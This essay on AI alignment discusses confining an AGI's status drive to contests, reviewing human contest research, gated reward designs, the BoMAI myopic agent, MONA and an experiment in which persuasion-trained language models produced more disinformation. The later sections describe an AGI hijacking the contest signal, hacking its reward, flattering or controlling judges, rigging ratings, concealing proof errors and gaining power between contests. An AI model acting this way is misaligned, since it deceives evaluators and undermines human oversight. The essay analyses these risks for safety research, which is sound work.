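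Ginsburgh and van Ours also used the draw to separate the effect of a high rank from the effect of being a good pianist. They found that pianists who ranked higher because of a lucky draw were later more successful, judged by their recordings and by the opinions of Belgian critics. The sample was small, with about a dozen finalists in each of eleven competitions, but the result suggests that record companies and critics treated the ranking as better evidence of talent than it was.

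Competition can affect the art as well as the artist's career. In a small experiment that the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982, girls made paper collages at a party. Some competed for prizes, while others knew that the prizes would be raffled. Artists rated the competitors' collages less creative. Professional designers may respond differently. The economist Daniel Gross studied online contests for commercial logos in *Creativity Under Fire* (2020) and found that some competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier entries. When competition was heavy, many stopped submitting new work.

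The logo designers' client rated their entries during the contest, so they could learn what this judge liked. Film studios spend millions of dollars campaigning for Oscar votes. When only the judges' opinion decides who wins, studying and courting the judges can help an entrant more than improving the work, and a capable AGI might be much better than any human artist at studying and courting them.

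## Can rank be earned by cooperation instead of by winning?

Rank is relative, but any number of agents can earn esteem for meeting a standard. In a chess tournament among ten agents, one finishes first and one finishes last, however well they all play. If an examiner instead gives a certificate to anyone who can solve twenty chess problems in an hour, all ten may earn one. The cooperative version of the design relies on this difference, since an AGI that wanted esteem for useful work would have no reason to mind when others earned it too.

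In practice rank and esteem are hard to separate. A driving licence shows that its holder met a standard, but few people admire anyone for having one, because most adults do. Besley argues in *Status Incentives* that the status conveyed by rewards such as "employee of the month" depends on how scarce they are and on a clear rule that gives them only to people who deserve them. An organisation therefore can't make all its staff feel honoured just by giving out more awards.

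### What a threshold is worth to someone who wants rank

In the model in *Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007), the organiser of a contest sorts the contestants into classes by performance. Each contestant values a class at the number of contestants in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. If the organiser ranks ten contestants from first to tenth, the winner gets 9, the runner-up gets 8 − 1 = 7, and the contestant in last place gets −9. The ten values add up to zero however the organiser draws the classes.

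Their classes have a fixed number of places, but the same count works for a certificate that anyone can earn. If six of the ten agents pass, each has four agents below and none above, so the certificate is worth 4. If a seventh passes, it is worth 3, and if all ten pass, it is worth nothing.

If a contest replaced its ranking with a threshold, an agent that wanted rank would still have a reason to stop others from passing. The rivalry would end only among agents that wanted to meet the standard, or to be respected for meeting it, regardless of how many others also met it. A designer who chose the cooperative version would therefore have to change what the agent wants as well as how the contest rewards it.

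Ranking does get people to work, and the model shows how much effort an organiser loses by using fewer classes. Contestants differ in ability, and the same effort is easier for abler contestants. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives these totals of effort for ten contestants.

| Classes | Value of the top class | Value of the bottom class | Expected total effort |
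|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of one | 9 | −9 | 30 |
| Two classes of five | 5 | −5 | 22.7 |
| One winner and nine others | 9 | −1 | 8.2 |
| One class of ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing contestants into two equal classes produces about three-quarters of the effort that a full ranking does. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that the best division into two classes always produces at least half, provided that outstanding talent is not too rare (precisely, that the distribution of ability has an increasing failure rate). If outstanding talent is rare enough, the best design singles out one winner and puts everyone else in the same class. Most contestants are then mediocre and have a reasonable chance of winning the single prize, while the occasional brilliant one has so little competition that only a large reward will make her try hard.

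The contestants in this model cannot sabotage one another. In the French experiment on sabotage, where students could pay to take points from their rivals, most of the benefit of ranking disappeared. An organiser might accept losing a quarter of the effort in exchange for less sabotage. But with two classes of five, the fifth and sixth contestants still compete for the last place in the upper class, so coarser classes may only move the sabotage to the boundary.

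A threshold that anyone can reach has a different drawback. When Moldovanu and colleagues were writing, New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art put companies that gave more than $100,000 in its "Chairman's Circle" and those that gave between $60,000 and $100,000 in its "Director's Circle". One company's gift didn't push another out of its circle. But a company that gave $80,000 got no higher title than one that gave $60,000, so the titles gave it no reason to give the extra $20,000.

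### The tournament at Robbers Cave

The best-known attempt to replace rivalry with shared work took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes the experiment. The 22 boys were about 11, came from stable middle-class families and did not know one another, so old grudges could not explain any quarrels. The staff split them into two groups of eleven and kept the groups apart until each had its own leaders and habits and had named itself, one the Rattlers and the other the Eagles. Two Eagles left because of homesickness before the groups met.

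The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent-pitching, cabin inspections, skits and a treasure hunt. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife. The boys could check the results of the ball games for themselves, but the staff judged the inspections, the skits and the treasure hunt, and adjusted the points to keep the scores close.

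At first the winners gave three cheers for the losers. Then the Eagles lost the first tug-of-war, found the Rattlers' flag on the ball field and burned it. The next morning the Rattlers seized the Eagles' flag, and fist fights broke out. That night the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin and turned over beds. The Eagles then raided the Rattlers' cabin with sticks and bats, and afterward filled socks with rocks in case the Rattlers came back.

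The staff rigged the treasure hunt so that the Eagles would win it and therefore the tournament. While the Eagles celebrated, the Rattlers stole their knives and medals and offered to return them if the Eagles crawled on their bellies. By the end, neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

The raids earned no points. The boys used them to get the satisfaction, and finally the prizes, that they hadn't got from the contest. Boys who weren't playing joined in the hostility too. Everett, a Rattler who sat out the first baseball game, shouted louder insults than any of his teammates on the field.

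Each group was also at its most cooperative when it was most hostile to the other. Mason, who became the Eagles' leader during the tournament, had shown no interest in chores before it, but organised a cleaning detail once the staff began scoring the cabins. Sherif and colleagues conclude that friendly habits within a group do not automatically extend to outsiders. Someone who earns standing by serving his own side may earn more by harming the other. Mills, the Rattlers' leader, did so when he came back from the night raid with Mason's jeans.

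### Shared tasks

The groups remained hostile after the tournament ended. They spent most of the next day apart. Over the following two days, the staff brought them together seven times for meals, films, fireworks and other activities that gave them no shared task. At lunch on the second of those days, they threw mashed potatoes at each other.

The staff then tried what they called superordinate goals, which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. They secretly shut off the camp's water at a tank on the mountain, covered the valve with boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. Boys from both groups searched the pipeline, met at the tank and took turns clearing the tap for about 45 minutes, until the adults finished the job. The thirstier Eagles drank first and no Rattler objected, but the two groups were throwing food again that evening.

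The effect built up over several tasks. The groups pooled their money to rent the film *Treasure Island*. On a camping trip, the staff pretended that the truck that was to fetch lunch had broken down, and the boys pulled it uphill with the rope from the tug-of-war. The Eagles and Rattlers held separate ends at first but had mixed by the second pull. On the way home, the Rattlers bought malted milks for all twenty boys with five dollars they had won in an earlier contest.

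Before the shared tasks, the Rattlers gave 6.4 percent of their friendship choices to Eagles, and afterwards they gave 36.4 percent. The Eagles' share of choices going to Rattlers rose from 7.5 to about 27 percent. Unfavourable ratings fell from 53 to 4.5 percent of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles, and from 77 to 23 percent of the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers.

The researchers had no comparison camp where hostile groups simply waited, so time and the excitement of the trip may account for some of the change. The seven failed meetings make this less likely, because the boys were no friendlier after them than before. The boys also cooperated to get water, lunch and a film, without anyone offering them standing for it, so the experiment supports giving rivals a shared goal more than it supports rewarding them with esteem.

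### How the staff ran the camp

The psychologist and writer Gina Perry has studied the experiment's records and interviewed some of the people who took part. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) argues that the adults did much more than watch. They picked boys who were good at sport, hoping they would be more competitive. They were there while the boys planned raids, and took photographs instead of stopping them. Two cooks threatened to quit over the swearing and the food fights.

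Perry also writes that staff supplied the matches for burning flags, but in the original report, one of the Eagles found them. If she is right, the adults contributed to the incident that started the raids.

Robbers Cave was Muzafer Sherif's third such study, and he had abandoned one in New York State the year before. Sherif reported that the boys there blamed the camp's administration for the friction. Perry found that they had some reason to. Staff pulled down a tent so that one group would blame the other, and a boy found a notebook full of observations about them. When a winning team congratulated its opponents, its counsellor called the players "soft". The boys at this camp had been able to make friends before the staff divided them, and according to The Psychologist, they responded to the contest with sportsmanship and reconciliation.

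Perry's evidence also has limits. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018), she says that many of the men remembered little after sixty years, and that she spoke only to those she could find who were willing to talk. But much of her case rests on the archives and on O. J. Harvey, who helped run the camp and told her that the staff let the Eagles win because they feared the group would fall apart.

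*Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) points out that manipulating an experiment does not make the theory behind it false. Robbers Cave still shows that a tournament can lead strangers to fight outside it when the adults in charge want and allow the fighting. It provides little evidence of how often that would happen under referees who stopped the first raid, and the behavior of the 1953 boys suggests that earlier friendships can prevent it. The reconciliation was no more natural than the conflict, since the staff arranged every emergency that brought the groups together.

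### Esteem for contributing

Other experiments have tested whether people will contribute for esteem alone. In *Nice Guys Finish First* (2006), Charlie Hardy and Mark Van Vugt had members of small groups choose between keeping money and giving it to the group. Generosity earned status, as in the games that Anderson and colleagues describe, and people gave more when others could see their contributions. The most generous members were also chosen most often as partners for later tasks.

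Awards can have a lasting effect even when they bring no money and nobody knows the winner's real name. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Jana Gallus (2017) studied about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. A random draw decided which qualifying newcomers received a badge for their user page and a mention on a public list of winners. Recipients were about 20 percent more likely than the others to be active the following month, and some of the difference lasted a year.

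Because Gallus chose the winners at random, the award must have caused the difference. It is less clear why the editors valued it. They may have enjoyed standing above newcomers who had no badge, or, as Gallus thinks more likely, they may have begun to feel that they belonged. An AGI's designers would want it to value belonging, because that doesn't depend on anyone else going without. Editors can also stay active without improving the encyclopedia.

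Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Scott Lee (2014) came closer to separating esteem from rank in *Awards Unbundled*. They studied trainees in a national programme for community health workers in Zambia, and varied whether the trainees could expect recognition from their employer, publicity for their success, or information about how they compared with their classmates. Recognition and publicity improved the trainees' performance, but comparison worsened it, especially among the weaker trainees. The decline began as soon as the researchers announced the comparison.

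Ashraf and colleagues suggest that weak trainees tried less hard to avoid finding out how weak they were. The French students who decoded letters, however, worked harder when they could see one another's scores. A low score in training for a career might threaten a person's self-image, which a low score at a pointless task probably wouldn't. The Zambian result is the most encouraging evidence for the cooperative version because it shows people working for public esteem and doing better when nobody ranks them. But it may depend on a human wish to avoid bad news about oneself, which an AGI might not have.

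### Help for show

People give esteem for the help they notice, so an agent that wanted esteem could get it without being much use to anyone, sometimes just by claiming credit for what others had done. After the boys at Robbers Cave restored the water, they disagreed about who had found the valve. Such disputes can arise even when nobody lies. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much of various household tasks each partner did. Most couples' answers added up to more than 100%, probably because people remember their own work best. A record of who did what would settle some of these disputes, as long as the contributors couldn't edit it.

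Keeping records leads people to do whatever the records count. Wikipedia's editors jokingly call an obsession with their number of edits "editcountitis". Someone who corrects a thousand commas will have a higher count than someone who spends a month correcting one medical article.

People also esteem sacrifice, whether or not it does much good. Hardy and Van Vugt found in one experiment that the more people sacrificed to be generous, the more status they earned. This makes sense if observers want to know who is committed to the group, since a large sacrifice is hard to fake. But an agent rewarded this way would learn to prefer help that required a large sacrifice over equally useful help that required a small one. The people it helped might also be poor judges, and an agent skilled at persuasion could make a small favour look like a large one.

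The most dangerous way to earn esteem for solving problems is to create the problems yourself. As part of an experiment, the staff at Robbers Cave broke the water supply so that the boys would fix it. Niels Högel, a nurse in northern Germany, gave patients drugs that stopped their hearts so that he could impress his colleagues by reviving them. In 2019 a court in Oldenburg convicted him of 85 murders. Staff at his first hospital had noticed how often patients collapsed on his shifts, but the hospital let him go with a good reference, and he kept killing patients at the next one.

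The hospital could not have judged Högel properly by his resuscitations alone, because some of them succeeded. It also had to ask why there were so many emergencies. Similarly, an overseer who wanted to reward an AGI for stopping cyberattacks would need to find out, from someone other than the AGI, whether it had left the system vulnerable to them. Rewarding prevention instead of rescue would help, but prevention is much harder to see, and a nurse who spots a wrong dose before anyone gives it may get no thanks.

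Even useful, honest help can turn into a contest if people care who gives the most. The potlatch is an extreme case, in which a chief who could not match his rival's gifts lost face. Such rivalry can do good, as when two rich families give more to a hospital because each wants to outdo the other. It does harm when the donors pay for a second building with their name on it instead of the nurses the first one needs, or when one of them, to remain the largest donor, discourages others from giving.

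Anonymous giving would prevent this, but it would also remove the public esteem that motivates people to give. A compromise is to publish the names of everyone who has given enough, without the amounts. Donors who want to be thanked can all appear on the list, but a donor who wants to be first will look for another way to reveal how much he gave.

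## How could a status drive be tied to a contest in a brain-like AGI?

A donor who wants to be first can get round a list that leaves out the amounts, because the list doesn't change what he wants. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could try to change the want itself, since they write the reward function. The simplest way to confine a status drive there is to reward status only during a contest:

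*R* = *B* + *w* · *g* · *s*

*R* is the reward at a given moment, and *B* is every part of it unrelated to status. The signal *s* measures how much status the AGI has just gained or lost, and the weight *w* sets how much status matters compared with everything else. The gate *g* is 1 inside the contest and 0 outside it. If *w* is 2, a status gain of *s* = 0.5 adds 1 to the reward during a tournament but nothing at dinner.

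The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has built such an AGI, and a real reward function would have many more terms.

Even the weight of the status drive would be hard to set. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses a similar problem with Sympathy Reward, his name for a proposed innate reward for believing that one's friends feel good. He expects a useful range between a reward so strong that it crowds out every other motive and one so weak that it does nothing, but he doesn't know where that range lies.

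The gate also gives the AGI a reason to want contests to continue. Suppose *B* is 1 per hour both inside and outside the contest, *w* is 2, and the AGI does well enough for *s* to average 0.5. The AGI then gets a reward of 2 for an hour inside the contest and 1 for an hour outside. It would prefer a tournament that never finished, but a bounded arena has to end. Programmers could scale *s* so that an average contestant gets zero, but an AGI that usually beat its rivals would still get more reward inside the contest than outside.

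### Telling when the contest is on

The organisers could open the gate by sending the AGI's computer a signal when play starts, and close it by sending another when play stops. The AGI would then have a reason to take over the channel that carries the signals, or to persuade the organisers to leave the gate open. If the code accepted signals from any organiser, the AGI could also organise its own contest and invite weak opponents.

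Alternatively, the programmers could train a classifier, a program that sorts situations into kinds, to recognise contests from what the AGI perceives and thinks. This classifier would share a problem that Byrnes describes in human social instincts. He thinks people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, gaits and speech. These reliably pick out family members and leave out bacteria, but people differ about cases in between, and only some care about the feelings of flies. Byrnes also thinks we constantly choose, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, depending partly on which feels better. A contest detector that relied on the AGI's own view of a situation could drift in the same way. An AGI that enjoyed winning might come to treat a budget meeting as a debate, because doing so would open the gate on its status drive.

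The programmers could correct the classifier whenever it made a mistake, but they would face what Byrnes calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". If they keep correcting it, the AGI will eventually meet situations, perhaps created by new technology, in which their labels no longer match what they intended. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If they stop correcting it, the AGI will keep learning, and the old labels will lose their meaning as its picture of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unappealing but leans towards continuing to update, since people already live that way.

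### Wants that outlast the contest

Even a perfect gate would control only when the AGI receives the reward, not when the AGI is motivated to seek it. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict what leads to reward, and the AGI acts on those predictions both during and outside contests. If compliments from mathematicians usually come just before a reward during contests, the critic will learn to value compliments.

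Suppose that after many contests the critic values a compliment at 1, and that each compliment moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward that follows. Ten unrewarded compliments outside the contest lower the estimate to about 0.35. Ten compliments at the next contest, each followed by a reward of 1, raise it to about 0.77. So the AGI goes on wanting compliments in both places. A better critic would keep separate estimates for the two settings, but it would still have to extrapolate to new ones. A chance to become world-famous by publishing stolen results might come only once, and the AGI would act before it learned that fame outside the contest brings no reward.

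Animal experiments suggest that if a brain-like AGI learned as animals do, a want that had faded in familiar settings could return in new ones. In 2011 Mark Bouton and colleagues reported on rats that learned to press a lever for food in one chamber. In a second chamber, pressing the lever produced no food, and the rats mostly stopped. When the researchers moved them to a third chamber, the rats began pressing again.

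The AGI would have reasons to act outside the contest even if all its estimates were accurate. The gate still allows it to want to win next week's match, and it can spend this week acquiring computers, spying on rivals or getting a friend appointed as judge to improve its chances. The gate removes its desire for admiration outside the contest, but not its desire for power that would help it win.

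### What should count as status?

The contest score is the easiest signal to use, because the code can read it from the scoreboard. Byrnes says he has ideas for making an AGI pursue certain goals ruthlessly, but he thinks they would work only for goals that are simple or concrete, have an immediate objective check, or relate to people's feelings. A high score fits the first two categories. However, he does not know how to build a ruthless optimiser that is both safe and useful, and an AGI that wanted a high score for its own sake would have a strong incentive to hack its reward.

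If *s* tracks the judges' approval instead, the AGI would either flatter the judges or try to control them, depending on when the approval counts. Byrnes describes the same problem in an AGI that people ask for a plan to keep later AIs safe. If it wants them to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it will at best try to please and convince them, whether or not the plan is sound. If it wants them to be pleased in the long term, it has a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

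Some researchers have hoped for an AGI that would do what people approve of without trying to extract their approval. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, March 2026) describes the version that Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s. Such an agent would do only what its supervisors would want, so it wouldn't lie to them. Byrnes doubts the training method meant to produce these agents, but he takes the idea seriously.

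The third candidate for *s* is the AGI's opinion of itself. A reward function that responded only to outward behaviour could not use this. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* explains that wanting something usually has effects only through the agent's actions, but can also have effects if someone else, or the agent's own reward function, can read the agent's thoughts. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward, the proposed innate reward for being well thought of, works mainly through the reward function's access to a person's thoughts.

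To build such a reward, programmers would have to find the AGI's concepts of human feelings in a model it had learned for itself. Byrnes considers giving the AGI human-like emotions, which could serve as labels for these concepts. He leans towards letting it watch many videos of people and then searching its model for concepts such as someone being pleased. He points out that programmers, unlike parents of teenagers, could also choose whom the AGI admired, by training a classifier to recognise those people.

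Because this reward responds to thoughts, the gate would have to distinguish between thoughts as well as between places. If it opened whenever the AGI imagined a contest, the AGI could enjoy imagined wins at any time.

### Two routes to pride

A child might learn all about Disney princesses because the cool older children at school like them, or because she loves the films. Byrnes calls the first route to pride "person-first" and the second "desire-first", and treats them as two ends of a spectrum.

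On the person-first route, the child sees that her knowledge pleases people she admires, and she finds their pleasure rewarding. On the desire-first route, she loves the films, so she finds other enthusiasts exciting and comes to admire them. Approval Reward then makes her proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

Byrnes suspects that the desire-first route also works more directly, through a sort of "cross-talk" between a person's excitement and their thoughts about other people's feelings. He used to think this came from mistakenly assuming that other people share one's tastes. If so, a clever AGI would soon correct the mistake and might lose the pride that depended on it. He now leans towards a mechanism that involves no false belief and so might last, but he is unsure of the details and thinks it very important to settle them.

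The person-first route lets programmers choose whose approval the AGI wants, but gives them little control over how it gets that approval. Byrnes expects an AGI on this route to lie for approval, as in his example of an AGI that wanted to please Hugh. Programmers could try waiting until the AGI has learned to win approval honestly, then stop updating its motives before it discovers dishonest methods. He doubts that this moment would ever come, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

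How well the AGI would have to perform to impress people would vary with the contest. If it admired a chess champion who was impressed only by wins at chess, it would have to play well to impress her. In an essay competition, it might do better by learning what the judges like to hear than by writing better essays.

The desire-first route does not have to start with a moral desire. Byrnes favours a dislike of confusion, which does not make an AGI safer by itself, because any agent with goals has a reason to avoid confusion. He wants it only because he thinks pride in truthfulness can grow out of it. To use this route in a contest, programmers would make the AGI enjoy the activity rather than the winning. The AGI would then resemble Nguyen's striving player, and the programmers would have replaced its status drive more than confined it.

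### An AGI that would rather be right than liked

Byrnes's favourite plan uses the desire-first route to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He imagines that one group already has a brain-like AGI, that others will have one within a year or two at most, and that attempts to stop the technology have failed. The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites. Its task would be to work out how the world could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, and to discuss the options with people. It would have to be disagreeable so that it kept pressing when it thought someone was making an important mistake, because an assistant that mainly wants people to feel helped will drop an argument too soon.

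He would leave out spite. In his account, the brain treats each person as more of a friend or more of an enemy, and the suffering of an enemy feels good. A related reward makes people want to pick fights with enemies. Programmers could leave out both by permanently setting the AGI to treat everyone as a friend. The AGI could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for their victims. But it might need to feel a trace of spite to understand spite in others, in which case the programmers might have to keep spite at a very low level, or include it only during training.

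An AGI with no enemies might be less motivated to win, because its sympathy for a disappointed rival would reduce the reward for beating him, much as a parent may prefer to let a child win at cards.

Status-seeking is harder to leave out because, on Byrnes's account, it comes from the same reward as pride. He thinks a desire for the approval of real people encourages flattery but also respect for democratic fairness, so he would keep some of that desire and try to balance it against the AGI's other motives.

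Byrnes says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse. The AGI could be wrong, or people could ignore it when it is right. It might escape and act on its own if it cared too much about the future, and it would concentrate on the wrong problems if it cared too little. He also finds the mechanism strangely convoluted, and says he would never have proposed it without the human example.

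Byrnes bases the human example partly on himself, attributing his scrupulous honesty to his dislike of confusion. He admits that the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. His introspection is weak evidence for a general mechanism, and surely some people love to understand things but lie readily. He acknowledges that disagreeable nerds also disagree with one another a great deal, but hopes researchers could give an AGI a stronger love of truth than any human has.

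Of the options he considers, the closest to a contest is an AGI that wants only to solve a self-contained problem in mathematics or engineering. His main objection is that this would not help enough, because even if one company's AGI were safely working on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, another company could still build a dangerous one. This objection applies to confinement as a plan for protecting the world, not as a way to make a particular AGI safer.

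### Reward that ends with the episode

The gated reward does not stop the AGI from gaining power between contests to prepare for the next one. An agent that cared only about the contest it was in would have no reason to do this. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

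BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward it expects over the *m* steps of the current episode,

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*</sub>

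and gives no weight to later episodes. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, after he leaves, and by then it has already received all the reward it cares about. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it.

BoMAI has a loophole because it has to learn whether its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory, and the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well. If it settled on the second, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

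Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs *ℓ* cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis can use less memory if it models the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to interfere with it.

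The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI's set of hypotheses includes the truth about the world and about its human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. The second is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which BoMAI can influence its current reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true hypothesis. The proof also requires a room that lets no information out and a computer that nobody has tampered with.

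Under the first assumption, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and consults the mentor less and less. If the second assumption also holds, the probability that it eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0. Some evidence supports the assumption about memory. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning agents, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This fits the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the exact assumption.

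Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could discover a bad answer and try again. BoMAI might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room, but he could prevent it by doing nothing once he left.

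A status drive in that room would also lose its concern with lasting standing. BoMAI could have a drive to win today's match but not to become champion, because next week's match has no value to it today. Standing normally lasts from one contest to the next, which is much of what makes it worth having.

A brain-like AGI might also plan past the end of an episode. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually gets a reward right away, because she feels proud of her plan today and perhaps tells her friends about it. If he is right, an AGI rewarded only during contests could still make plans that ran for years, as long as thinking about them during a contest made it proud.

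*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) continues the theoretical work on unambitious agents. In 2020 David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied short horizons in systems that people can run, and showed that training can undermine them. They rewarded learners only for immediate results, but an outer process repeatedly copied the more successful learners. Some learners then gave up immediate reward for more reward later, because the outer process favoured those that did.

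In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called MONA, which trains a system on the immediate results of each step and on an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA largely prevented this. The method gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. It also depends on the overseer's judgement, so a system could still gain by misleading the overseer about a step's value.

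### One AGI and three signals

Consider an AGI that values its rating in mathematics contests. Two contestants receive the same ten problems, and whoever proves more of them wins. The organisers use the rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess, in which a player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>opponent</sub> − *R*<sub>own</sub>)/400</sup>)

After a match, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is the player's expected score. An AGI rated 2,800 has an expected score of 0.91 against an opponent rated 2,400. If *K* is 20, it gains 1.8 points if it wins and loses 18.2 if it loses.

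Suppose first that *s* is the number of rating points gained. As long as the ratings are accurate, the AGI gains nothing on average from any opponent, so the only honest way to keep gaining points is to get better at mathematics. But if an opponent who plays like a 2,400 were rated 2,800, the AGI would gain about 8 points a match on average. Something like this happened in chess in the 1990s, when Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, became one of the highest-rated players in the United States by playing huge numbers of games against fellow inmates, in a closed group whose ratings had drifted upwards. An AGI with this drive would lie to a referee for points, though not to a journalist for fame. It could also produce overrated opponents on purpose by paying other contestants to lose to them, or try to edit the ratings database.

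Now suppose that a panel of mathematicians marks the proofs and *s* tracks how pleased they are. The AGI would learn which judges like short arguments and which tend to skim long calculations, where they might miss a gap. The organisers could require proofs that a computer can check line by line, which some mathematicians already write. The AGI could then not get credit for an invalid step, but it could still exaggerate the importance of a result. It would also have reason to charm the judges between contests, because their feelings about it would affect their reactions at the next one.

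If *s* is the AGI's opinion of itself, the AGI's conduct depends on what it takes pride in. On the person-first route, it might want to be a mathematician whom a particular medal winner would admire, and it would probably learn to look like such a mathematician. On the desire-first route, it would enjoy understanding a proof and take pride in explaining it truthfully, even to a rival who could use the explanation against it in their next contest.

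The morning after a contest, an AGI might find a gap in its winning proof that nobody else has noticed. If it wants rating points, it will keep quiet unless someone is likely to find the gap. If it wants the judges' approval, it will confess only if they would admire the confession more than they minded the mistake, and it might even plant small mistakes in future proofs so that it could confess to them. An AGI that took pride in being truthful would want to report the gap at once, but the gate is closed after the contest, so confessing brings no reward for pride. It might still confess out of a habit it learned during contests, but that habit would weaken each time it went unrewarded. To keep the AGI honest after contests, the programmers would have to leave the gate open for pride in truthfulness and close it for pride in rank, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that distinguishes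 between the two.

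## What have AI systems done when placed in contests?

Nobody has built an AGI whose status drive switches off after a contest, so its behavior can't be tested yet. Today's AI systems, which are built on large language models, compete for simulated votes, test scores and points in games, but nobody has shown that any of them has a status drive. Their training often rewards high scores, and they imitate people who care about rank, so they can behave like rivals without wanting anyone's esteem.

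The behaviour of these systems is therefore better evidence about contests and scoring than about the drive for status. It is still useful to contest designers, because if a system with no known interest in rank finds a weakness in the scoring, an AGI that badly wanted to win would probably find it too.

### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, all played by another language model, commented on both and chose the one they preferred.

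El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to write more like the version most readers chose. The second also trained it to predict the readers' comments, and models trained this way won slightly more often on average. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for deception and other harmful content. The results here are for the second method.

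| Contest | Model | Contests won after training | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
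| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media. This was Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models, such as Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in election disinformation.

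The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the harmful behaviour still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as made of soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80.

Llama's social media posts were the exception, containing less disinformation after training and still winning more often. Under the first method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, but the pitches won barely more often. So deception can't have been the main reason for winning in every contest. Perhaps readers liked confident, specific writing, and the models sometimes made up the specifics.

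The results also depended on who was judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income, instead of by a life story. Populist rhetoric again rose, by 19 percent on average, and misrepresentation by 18 percent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 percent.

Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They saw two descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy, so an invented feature could count in a pitch's favour. El and Zou think real users who can draw on outside knowledge might penalise invented features, which would weaken the effect.

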